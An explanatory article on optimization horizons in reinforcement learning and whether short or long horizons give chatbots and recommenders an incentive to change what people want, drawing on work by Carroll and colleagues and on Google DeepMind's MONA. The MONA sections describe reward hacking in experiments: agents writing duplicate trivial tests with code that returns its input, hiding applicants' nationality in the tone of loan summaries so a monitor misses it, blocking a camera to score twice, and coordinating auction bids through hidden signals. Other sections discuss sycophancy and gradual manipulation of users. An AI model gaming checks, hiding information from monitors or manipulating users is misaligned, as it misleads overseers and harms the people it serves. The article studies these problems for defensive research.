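# Optimization horizon and the incentive to change what people want

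## What an optimization horizon is, and what counts as influence on a person

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a person or program gives the result a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts when training chooses or reinforces an action. A chess program with a horizon of one move will take a pawn even when doing so loses its queen on the next move, a mistake that a program with a longer horizon would avoid.

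The problem gets harder when the score comes from people's reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a click or a return visit next week. A system can get more of these by serving people better or by changing them so that they are easier to please. Changing someone tends to take a while. A training method that counts only the next reaction doesn't reward a change that brings better reactions a week later, but it also misses any damage that shows up a week later. Researchers have given opposite advice based on these two facts.

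### Reward, turns and discounting

A chatbot's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply, given the conversation so far. A turn is one reply and the person's reaction to it. The reward is a number for that turn, for example 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for anything else. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up reward before starting again. The developer chooses whether an episode lasts one turn, one conversation or a month of conversations.

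The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks reward for each turn of delay. Training aims at the return, the discounted sum of everything still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

At γ = 0, only the next reaction counts. At γ = 0.9, a thumbs-up given ten turns after that reaction counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one.

Small changes in γ can change which action is best, and the best action can switch more than once as γ rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork in the road. The right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5 and falls to zero when γ is 0 or 1. The best policy goes left when γ is very small or very large, and right in between. In a conversation, the right-hand branch would be a reply that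 delights the person one turn later and disappoints them just as much the turn after. As the horizon lengthens, that reply becomes attractive and then unattractive again.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use "horizon" to mean the length of an episode, how many steps ahead an agent plans, or how far into the future rewards still carry significant weight after discounting. The best behaviour can differ depending on which of these horizons is used.

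If the horizon is the episode length, training adds up reward for H turns and ignores everything after that. If the horizon is the planning depth, the system plans H turns ahead at every turn, takes the first step of the best plan it finds, and then plans H turns ahead again from the resulting state. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) applies both readings to a recommender that can show either news or clickbait, where clickbait gets the click but lowers the user's trust afterwards. In an episode of two recommendations, the best policy shows news first and clickbait last, because there is no later step for the lost trust to affect. When the system replans two steps deep at every turn, there is always a later step, so the best policy shows news every time.

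A planner with a moving window sees new rewards at each step, so it can make a plan and then abandon it. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ for each further step, avoids this inconsistency. Geometric discounting still has an effective horizon, though, and for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one.

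The effective horizon of a discount factor γ is usually defined as 1/(1−γ) steps, the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. That gives 10 turns at γ = 0.9 and 100 turns at γ = 0.99. Turns beyond the horizon still count: at γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies after the tenth turn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that holds all but a fraction ε of the weight. At γ = 0.9, it takes 29 turns to capture 95% of the weight. So a reported "effective horizon of ten turns" does not rule out credit for influence whose reward comes on turn twenty.

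*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" in a different sense, as a measure of how much data a learner needs in a given environment. Developers may also choose a short horizon for reasons that have nothing to do with people. *POMRL* (2022) studies planners that learn their model of the world from limited data. It finds that the best planning horizon can be shorter than the one used in the final evaluation, and that the best horizon grows as data accumulate.

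### What common training methods count

Most chatbots learn how to behave through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high predicted scores. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the version behind ChatGPT, in which the training environment presents a prompt, the model produces one response, the reward model scores the pair, and the episode ends. The person's next message therefore doesn't affect the reward.

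*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes this set-up as a bandit problem, in which the whole response is one action with one reward. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) points out that full reinforcement learning reduces exactly to a bandit problem if actions have no effect on the next state. This condition holds during training, because the next prompt doesn't depend on the last reply, but it fails in a real conversation, where the reply shapes what the person writes next. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the same training in finer detail, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and each response as an episode. A horizon of several hundred tokens can therefore still be a horizon of one turn.

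Ordinary RLHF has a myopic objective when the horizon is counted in turns, and using the trained model in a long conversation amounts to replanning one turn ahead at each turn. This objective can still reward influence within a single reply, such as flattery. The incentive also depends on whose reaction supplies the score. When paid raters judge other people's conversations, the direct incentive is to sway the rater, and the user is affected indirectly. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve users' well-being, still describes preference training as favouring whatever feels supportive in the moment over longer-term outcomes.

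Conversation-level reward extends the horizon to the whole exchange, but the preferences it rewards depend on how the conversation is scored. If the user rates each reply as it arrives and training adds up the ratings, the user judges each reply by their preferences at that moment. If the user gives one verdict at the end, they judge the whole conversation by the preferences they have then, which the conversation may have changed. A developer could also learn a user's preferences beforehand and score simulated conversations against them, so that the initial preferences still determine the score however much the user changes. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues did not know of the reply-by-reply version as common practice.

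When engineers train a recommender system with reinforcement learning, the reward is usually engagement at each step, added up over the user's later activity. But a recommender can acquire a long horizon without explicitly planning ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe one that predicts, for each candidate video, how long the user's whole session will last, and then shows the video with the highest prediction. YouTube optimized session watch time in this greedy way in 2016. What happens later in the session depends on the recommender's own later choices, so repeatedly retraining the predictor on data from the deployed system and redeploying it works like a standard reinforcement learning method, in which retraining evaluates the current policy and the greedy choice improves it. With accurate enough predictions, this loop converges on the policy that a full long-horizon method would find.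 On real platforms this is probably only roughly true, since predictions are imperfect, users change, and filtering and re-ranking affect which videos are shown. The best way to determine such a system's horizon is to look at its metrics.

Rewarding a distant outcome does not guarantee that training can use it, either. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tried to optimize a dialogue system directly for predicted long-term retention, meaning whether users would keep coming back. This raised predicted retention less than half as much as optimizing a composite of more immediate signals did, because the distant signal barely distinguished candidate replies. The results come from simulated dialogues and a model's predictions of retention, so they are evidence about how much signal training gets from a distant outcome, not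 about how real users behave.

### A model in which preferences move

The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function, so it doesn't fit a person whose tastes change. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states of the outside world (for a chatbot, the conversation so far), a set Θ of preference states, a set A of actions, a transition rule T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), and a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each preference state θ. A preference state is everything in a person that affects how they rate the system's actions, including tastes, beliefs and mood. The transition rule gives the probability of the next state and the next preference state together, so a single action can change both the conversation and the person.

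That last definition is deliberately broad. The authors acknowledge that it seems strange to call a change of belief a change of reward, but methods that learn rewards from clicks and ratings capture beliefs, appetites and biases along with preferences, and can't reliably separate them.

The family of reward functions makes it possible to evaluate what happens in one preference state using the preferences held in another. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later, she asks it to forget all that and order a burger. Her earlier and later preferences give the same action different scores. The model includes both scores, but it has no rule for which one counts unless someone adds one.

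The rule that many systems adopt without discussion is real-time reward, in which each step answers to the preference state the person is in at that step:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Because θₜ depends on what the system did earlier, this approach can reward influence, even though the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. Carroll and colleagues give an example with two preference states. In the original state, the person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the altered state, the scores are 25 and 20. Influencing the person puts or keeps them in the altered state, and leaving them alone keeps them in or returns them to the original one. In both states, the person prefers being left alone by 5 points. Yet over three turns, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20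 + 25 = 45. With a horizon of one turn, leaving them alone scores higher, 5 to 0.

45 is better than 15 only if the two states' numbers share a scale. Someone who thinks they do could reply that the altered person is simply happier. The authors doubt that reward learning will ever produce numbers reliable enough for such comparisons, and they would give more weight to the fact that every version of the person objects.

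### Influence, and an incentive for it

People change their minds without any help from software, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. Write ξ^θ for the path that a person's preference state takes over time. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of those paths:

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{noop})$$

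Holding someone in place counts, then, if left to themselves they would have moved on.

An objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that is best under it influences the person. If even one of the best policies does not influence them, there is no incentive in this sense, although training might still settle on one that does. An incentive is a property of the objective, so its presence does not mean that a training run will find such a policy.

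This definition of an influence incentive does not require intent. Suppose a developer rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to change people's preferences. The best policy influences people, so the objective has an influence incentive even though it doesn't refer to people. Earlier definitions, based on causal diagrams, would treat this influence as an accidental side effect and exclude it. Carroll and colleagues include it because they doubt that accidental changes are reliably milder than targeted ones, and they cite a simulated recommender by Farquhar and colleagues (2022) in which that assumption fails.

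The definition also covers both good and bad influence. A tutor who changes what a pupil believes is influencing the pupil, and a therapy chatbot that leaves its user unchanged has failed. The paper gives two more examples. Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, but if a recommender turned him into a believer, he would always want to see them. Diana is slumped on the couch and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she has worked out, she is glad of the nudging. The two cases are mathematically identical, with the same scores and the same transitions, yet most readers will want the system to leave Bob alone and will be at least tempted to let it nudge Diana.

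The weakest part of the definition is probably the baseline. It is unclear what inaction would be for a chatbot that someone has just asked a question, since silence has effects too, or for a recommender, which has to show something. Studies of social media have compared ranking algorithms with a reverse-chronological feed, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all, and each comparison can give a different estimate of influence. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They advise taking more care about influence in settings where inaction is harder to define.

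### Three positions

One approach is to keep the horizon short, so that training doesn't reward a system for changing people in ways that raise its reward later. Another is to lengthen the horizon, so that training counts the delayed harms of things like clickbait. A third is to change the objective instead, for instance by penalizing shifts in people's preferences.

All three can be right about particular cases, because a longer horizon can make new kinds of influence possible, make known kinds worthwhile, or expose harm that a short one hides. They are also compatible, since a developer can both shorten the horizon and penalize preference shifts, and some researchers have supported more than one. Micah Carroll co-wrote a 2022 paper on penalizing the preference shifts that recommenders induce and a 2023 paper on manipulation that argues for keeping systems myopic. He is also the first author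 of the 2024 paper, which concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every influence incentive.

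## The case for short horizons

The case for myopic training is that it gives a reply no credit for changing the user in ways that raise later ratings. Suppose a straightforward reply would be rated 0.8. Another reply, which makes the user a little more dependent on the chatbot, would be rated only 0.6 but would raise each of the next ten ratings by 0.1. If training adds up ratings over the whole conversation without discounting, the second reply scores 0.8 higher than the first. Under a single-turn objective it scores 0.2 lower, so training pushes the chatbot away from it.

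Nobody has to know what dependence looks like for this to work. A developer who penalizes bad behaviour has to recognize it first. A single-turn objective gives no credit for slow grooming, for gradually lowering someone's standards, or for a strategy that nobody has thought of yet, because in each case the payoff arrives too late to count. (Good long-term plans lose their credit too, which is the main cost in helpfulness.)

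Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step, but a capable system that optimizes over many steps could shift the person gradually to raise engagement. They trace such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. In the diagram for a recommender, today's posts affect the user's state tomorrow, and that state affects tomorrow's reward. If training maximizes the sum of rewards, the system has an incentive to change the user, because doing so can raise tomorrow's reward. If only today's reward counts, tomorrow's reward is no longer part of the objective, so this path no longer creates that incentive.

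The other half of the argument for short horizons concerns detection. In 2023 YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering reinforcement learning on long-term metrics. One of the original motives was to reduce clickbait, which Carroll and colleagues call ironic because slow manipulation would probably be harder to detect and measure. Experiments on slow effects need many people and a lot of time. Short horizons are a safeguard that doesn't rely on detection, so they are most useful where detection is weakest. This reasoning favours short horizons, but Carroll and colleagues don't recommend myopic training, and they describe incentives that would survive it. Clickbait and posts that make people angry can be rewarded within a single step, and repeatedly retraining and tuning a short-horizon system may still favour whatever raises profits in the long run.

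### How MONA works

A system trained only on the next reaction may also be bad at anything that takes planning. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to remove the incentive while keeping the foresight (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025). It targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. It is multi-step when it requires at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. The dependence example qualifies because one reply creates the dependence and later replies earn reward from it.

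Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected return. Myopic optimization keeps only the first term of that sum, the immediate reward, and MONA then adds an approval term:

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model of human judgements or another AI system, as long as it judges the action by how good it looks and the action's observed consequences never feed back into the score.

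In the dependence example, an overseer would compare the two replies without seeing the next ten ratings. If she thinks dependence is bad for the user, she marks down the reply that encourages it, and the gap of 0.2 widens. She can also reward a reply that annoys the user now but helps later, such as a tutor's refusal to give away an answer. So the system can learn foresight, but only of a kind that makes sense to her. Ordinary RLHF, with its horizon of one turn, already comes close to this when raters think about long-term effects. MONA makes this foresight an explicit part of the approval and rules out approval based on results.

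Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal diagram to prove that MONA narrows an agent's incentives. Under ordinary training, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the state that the action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval. This is because neither later rewards nor anything downstream of them is part of the objective, so the agent gains nothing by controlling those rewards.

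The MONA paper also shows that the method can, in principle, perform well. If approval equals the value of the next state under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it picks the best first step given that the expert would take over afterwards. If approval equals the value under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy.

That last result should worry a developer as well, because "best possible" here means best by the measured reward, and the policy that scores best may be the one that builds dependence. An overseer who perfectly forecast future ratings and approved whatever raised them would bring back the incentive that the short horizon had removed. The protection comes from the overseer judging whether a plan is good rather than whether it will score well.

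A developer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode by counting rewards for M further steps and adding approval for what lies beyond. This gives rewards past the cutoff zero direct weight, whereas discounting leaves some weight on distant rewards. But when M is greater than 1, rewards past the cutoff still have an indirect effect, because they shape how the system will act at later steps, and those actions affect what the present step can earn. Farquhar and colleagues expect this coupling to be more benign than ordinary long-horizon training, but say its effects are hard to predict.

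### Three experiments, none with people

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the two with a language model, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward from the second step also counted towards the first.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. The code's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

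Agents trained the ordinary way learned to write tests that were correct but useless. Asked to sort a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the measured reward but lower on separate, high-quality tests.

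In the second setting, the model made a loan decision in two steps. It summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality, English or Welsh, predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor read each summary and penalized any mention or hint of nationality.

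With five seeds per method, MONA scored roughly 0.4 and ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both. The ordinarily trained model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not change.

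The monitor may not have taught the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, does not involve language. An agent on a 4×4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended behaviour is to push in one box and stop. The agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera's view with a box. For the approval term, the researchers computed a policy that behaved as intended and used its estimates of future value, with varying amounts of noise added.

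A fully myopic agent did not learn to block the camera, and blocking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon let it perform well without cheating. Longer horizons were also safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. But outside a toy world, a developer doesn't know how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes.

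*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates for a version of this setting with a neural network trained by a standard method. With ordinary training, the network cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath took these rates from the original team's released data, not from a new full-scale run, so they only confirm what the original runs found.

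In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected the agents to learn to collude under ordinary training but not under MONA, but they didn't settle on collusion under either. The ordinary agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their price limits in the size of their bids, and then went back to competing. The researchers blame a difficult learning set-up. Even when a myopic system behaves well, a long-horizon one might have behaved well too.

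None of these experiments involved human users, so none measured a change in human preferences. They support the claim that a system tends not to learn a step that sets up a later reward if training doesn't credit the step with that reward. This should also apply to conversations in which influencing the user lowers approval at first but increases reward later. The experiments don't show how much of the influence on real users follows this pattern.

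### What happens when approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues tested a variation on the loan setting that comes closer to the problem of influence. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the resulting reward as approval, instead of asking an overseer whether the summary looked good. The agent being trained still had a horizon of one step, but it learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy towards decisions that correlated with the applicant's nationality.

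The frozen copy plays roughly the same role as a user in a conversation. It responds in predictable ways, and the agent is rewarded for influencing it. A company that scored each reply by whether the user was still satisfied a week later would create a similar incentive, even if its training code had a horizon of one turn, because the score would depend on the user's later state.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest and most restrictive kind, the overseer asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself. In a looser version, she asks whether the action would be useful given that the AI system will carry on, and they expect this to often be the right choice. She might also leave the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. But traders who spotted the hidden nationality signal would correctly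 forecast a high reward, and she would approve a trick she had never noticed. At the other extreme, she watches the whole episode play out and makes the same calculation as ordinary training, which removes all the protection.

It is still unclear whether approval learned from data can be a safe middle ground. Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers that predict whether an action belongs to intended or cheating behaviour. The best version never cheated but did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that mostly fails at the task has little chance to cheat at it. The runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single seed. Longer training could produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

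### An overseer who can be swayed within one turn

Suppose the overseer in the dependence example mistakes the dependence for warmth and gives the reply that encourages it 0.3 more approval than the other reply. It now scores 0.9 against 0.8, so MONA trains the chatbot to give it. The theorem allows for this because the agent still has an incentive to control approval. Farquhar and colleagues say this directly and add that their method can't fix sycophancy, where a chatbot picks replies that match the user's beliefs over true ones.

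They defend the method on practical grounds. Single-step tricks are often easier to notice and prevent than strategies spread over many steps, so a developer should make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately, and use other methods to help the overseer judge. There is some support for this in the history of social media. Carroll and colleagues note that companies have had to push clickbait and angry posts down their rankings, so somebody at those companies did notice. They also give an example that points the other way. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because an authoritative tone fools the people who rate them, and a rater who has been fooled doesn't report a problem. (How much influence pays within a single reply is an empirical question with its own evidence.)

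The defence is weaker for users than for programming tests because the overseer may be the user, and conversation can change her. A single-turn objective doesn't reward the chatbot for changing her, but if she changes anyway, her later ratings will reflect her altered judgement. An overseer outside the conversation avoids that problem but knows less about the user they are trying to protect.

The other feature is that preparation can itself be rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a myopic agent may take the first step of a harmful strategy by accident, if that step scores well, and then be able to exploit it. They think this is very unlikely to matter in the real world without explicit planning. That seems too optimistic for influence on people, because a myopic objective filters out only preparation that lowers immediate approval. Flattery pleases people now, and may well make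 them easier to please later.

### From a myopic objective to a myopic agent

A more basic objection is that a system trained on one-step reward may end up with other aims. Training selects for behaviour, and very different internal aims can produce the same behaviour.

A language tutor trained with MONA might have an overseer who approves each reply according to whether it will help the student become fluent. The tutor could learn to give replies the overseer would approve of, or it could learn to pursue the student's fluency and use the approvals as hints about how to achieve it. The two are hard to tell apart during training. Afterwards, a tutor that pursues fluency might use guilt or false praise to keep a tired student at her lessons, which the overseer would never have approved. MONA's non-myopic approval arguably makes this more of a worry, because it rewards the system for acting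 as though it had long-term goals.

It isn't disputed that a system trained on a short horizon can still show long-range behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues observe that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. They cite a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo that questions the value of myopic training for similar reasons, and they accept that a model to which developers have given a lasting "character" might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Pretraining is another source of long-range behaviour, because novels and internet text are full of people manipulating each other over long periods. Carroll and colleagues call imitation of such text the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model. Shortening the horizon of a later training stage doesn't remove what the model learned from that text.

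Defenders of myopic training can grant all this and still think that removing the incentive is worth a lot. A long-horizon objective strengthens any tendency to prepare the user for later turns, whatever its origin. A single-turn objective doesn't, and if the tendency lowers approval at all, training works against it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox by starting from an agent that always cheated. MONA trained the cheating out in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. So the method can remove a bad strategy the agent already has, as well as keep it from finding one.

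That experiment answers only part of the objection. The agent was a small network in a grid, it had no pretraining that could have given it other goals, and it kept cheating during training, where the objective could correct it. A language model that prepared users only in situations that training never covered would get no such correction. The reversed monitor in the loan setting also suggests some caution about inferring behaviour from incentives. In that run, naming the applicant's nationality would have earned an immediate reward without any planning, and the model still didn't do it. The gap between incentive and behaviour there was in the wording of a summary, but in another system it could be in how the system treats people.

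On balance, the objection refutes the claim that myopic training produces myopic systems, but not the weaker claim that such training gives a system less reason to learn to influence people slowly. Even the method's inventors did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They thought the risks were still low enough to handle with monitoring and repair, but that developers should understand the trade-off before they needed the method.

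### What would show that myopic training fails

The argument can be tested with choices in which preparing the user lowers approval now but raises it later. Flattery after single-turn training would not refute the argument, because flattery can win approval immediately. Researchers could train one copy of a language model on single turns and another on whole conversations, then present both copies and the untrained original with many choices between immediate and later approval. If the single-turn copy gave up immediate approval to prepare the user more often than the original did, the central claim would be wrong for that model. If it did so equally often, single-turn training would have neither caused the problem nor reduced it.

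To tell the two tutors apart, researchers could train a system on far-sighted approval and then put it in situations where it can achieve the outcome the overseer used to favour only by means she would reject. If the system pursued that outcome anyway, it would have learned a long-term goal from one-step training.

Neither test would show whether short horizons protect users in practice. That would require a study that follows users of both kinds of chatbot, along with a comparison group, and measures how their preferences change over weeks or months. If the single-turn system's users changed as much as the other system's users, and objected to the changes as much, then most of the harmful influence was being rewarded within a single turn, and shortening the horizon had removed little of it.

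## The case for long horizons

Some ways of influencing people raise a system's reward immediately but lower it later. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader less likely to trust the next one. If training counts only today's click, it rewards the misleading headline, and the developer can't fix this by shortening the horizon because it can't get any shorter. If training also counts next week's clicks, an honest headline can score higher.

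A long horizon penalizes anything that makes users respond worse later, so, like a short horizon, it works without anyone having to recognize the bad behaviour. For example, a chatbot that praises a weak business plan may get a thumbs-up now and angry messages once the bank has refused the loan. This is one reason to train chatbots over several turns.

### Clickbait with numbers

Made-up scores can illustrate the effect of the horizon in the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues, in which a recommender loses a user's trust by showing clickbait. The recommender scores 3 for showing clickbait to a trusting user and 2 for showing news. With a disillusioned user, it scores 0 for clickbait and 1 for news. We assume for now that lost trust never returns.

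With a horizon of one step, the recommender starts by showing clickbait, because clickbait earns 3 points and news earns 2. After that, the user is disillusioned, and the best the recommender can do is show news for 1 point each time. Over ten recommendations it earns 3 + 9 = 12 points, while a recommender that always showed news would earn 20.

With an episode of two steps, there are four possible plans:

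| First recommendation | Second recommendation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| News | News | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| News | Clickbait | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Clickbait | News | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Clickbait | Clickbait | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The best plan is to show news and then clickbait, because the episode ends before the lost trust can lower any score. A longer episode only postpones the clickbait. With ten steps, the best plan is to show nine pieces of news and then one piece of clickbait, which scores 21 points.

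A recommender that replans two steps ahead before every recommendation keeps putting the clickbait off, so the user only ever gets news.

Many systems train on episodes that end, such as a single visit to a site. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a bonus that depends on the user's state when the episode ends. In the example, clickbait earns 1 point more than news at the last step, so news scores higher there too if the bonus for a trusting user exceeds the bonus for a disillusioned one by more than 1 point. If the bonus equalled all the future reward available under the best policy, even a one-step learner would find that policy. Nobody knows that reward in advance, so the method first estimates future reward under the existing policy. Using such a bonus is an indirect form of long-horizon training, and it brings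 back the incentive to change users in profitable ways, as MONA's approval would if the overseer approved whatever raised future reward.

The result also depends on how long users stay disappointed. If one piece of news restored the user's trust, a recommender could alternate clickbait with news and earn 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on. That averages 2 points, the same as showing news every time. With any discounting, alternating would score higher, because the 3 comes before the 1. A long horizon therefore gives little protection against tricks that users quickly forgive.

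### What YouTube tried

Carroll and colleagues write that YouTube successfully tested using a longer horizon to reduce clickbait, and they cite a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen, a researcher at Google Brain. Her team's published experiments support a narrower claim.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that used a learning algorithm called REINFORCE to propose videos for YouTube's homepage and for the panel beside each video. A separate model then ranked these videos together with suggestions from other sources. Each recommendation earned an immediate reward based on what the user did, with zero for a video the user didn't click. Training also credited it with rewards from later activity, over a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. The team discounted the later rewards to make the training signal less noisy, not because of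 a judgement about how much a user's future should matter.

A ten-hour horizon can capture a user getting annoyed and closing the site for the evening, but not a user slowly giving up on YouTube over a month.

The team's stated aim was long-term satisfaction, but they mainly reported watch time, in live tests that ran for several days. When they added some randomness to the recommendations and trained on the results, watch time rose by 0.07%. They then corrected for the training data having come from earlier recommenders. This nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the top-ranked videos and raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, but didn't significantly change watch time. Finally, they adapted the correction to account for users seeing many recommendations at once, which raised watch time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%.

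None of these tests compared a long horizon with a short one. In each test the old and new systems used the same reward function, so the gains came from other changes. None of the reported results measured clickbait. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that the gains cannot simply be added up, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

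The tests also don't show whether users were better off. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. The next change lowered the number of videos viewed and raised watch time, and they counted that as an improvement too. Both interpretations could be correct, but people also watch more when they find it hard to stop.

Chen's talk became known for what she said about the new system: "We can really lead the users towards a different state". She was contrasting this with recommending familiar content, and the system was meant to broaden users' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. The New Statesman quoted the remark, drawing on an article by Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter investigating how YouTube's recommendations affect people. Roose had found a recording of the talk that had fewer than a thousand views, according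 to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019).

Broader tastes may be good for people, but changing users so that they watch more is also influence that raises later reward. A horizon long enough to include the watch time lost because of clickbait will also include the watch time gained by changing users' tastes.

Google pursued the same goal with other methods. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), Jain, Wang and colleagues complained that most recommenders estimated immediate engagement and ignored how recommendations affected later behaviour. Their method, SlateQ, learns the long-term value of showing several items together. In a 2019 talk, *Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, Boutilier described a large-scale experiment with SlateQ on YouTube.

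By 2022, at least some of this work had moved to longer periods. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a paper listed on Minmin Chen's Google Research page, measured long-term experience by whether users came back. It found this hard to optimize because return visits are rare and provide little information about any one recommendation. Companies can also use retention to choose between finished models, which raises other problems. In a 2024 talk at QCon SF, a software conference, a Meta engineer reported that using rewards at several future horizons had increased daily active users and sessions. The talk recommended trying different horizons, since duration trades off against how confidently engineers can trace an outcome to its cause.

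### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives some support to longer horizons, but it mostly tests them together with other changes or over short periods.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. It describes a recommender trained on the discounted reward of a whole session, including how much of each item users listened to. This recommender scored higher than models trained by ordinary supervised learning, but the scores are estimates of how users would have responded, based on logged data and a model of user feedback rather than a live test. A simpler model trained on positively received recommendations also did fairly well. Like the session-level recommender, it was less prone than the remaining model to choose items with bad long-term results. Some of the benefit may therefore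 be available without full reinforcement learning.

Other teams have changed the feedback instead of the horizon. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video platform that trained its recommender partly on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day live test, reported satisfaction rose, dissatisfaction fell, and people spent more time watching. This is mildly encouraging for long-horizon training on engagement, since engagement and satisfaction rose together. The researchers interpret the extra time as sustained value to users, but a week is too short to show that.

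*Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) reports a longer test, in which customers of a large Asian e-commerce platform could tell the recommender in ordinary language what they wanted. Over three months, both user satisfaction and commercial results improved. Better feedback can partly substitute for a longer horizon, because a customer who can say "stop showing me these" alerts the system early to a problem that might otherwise appear only when she stops visiting.

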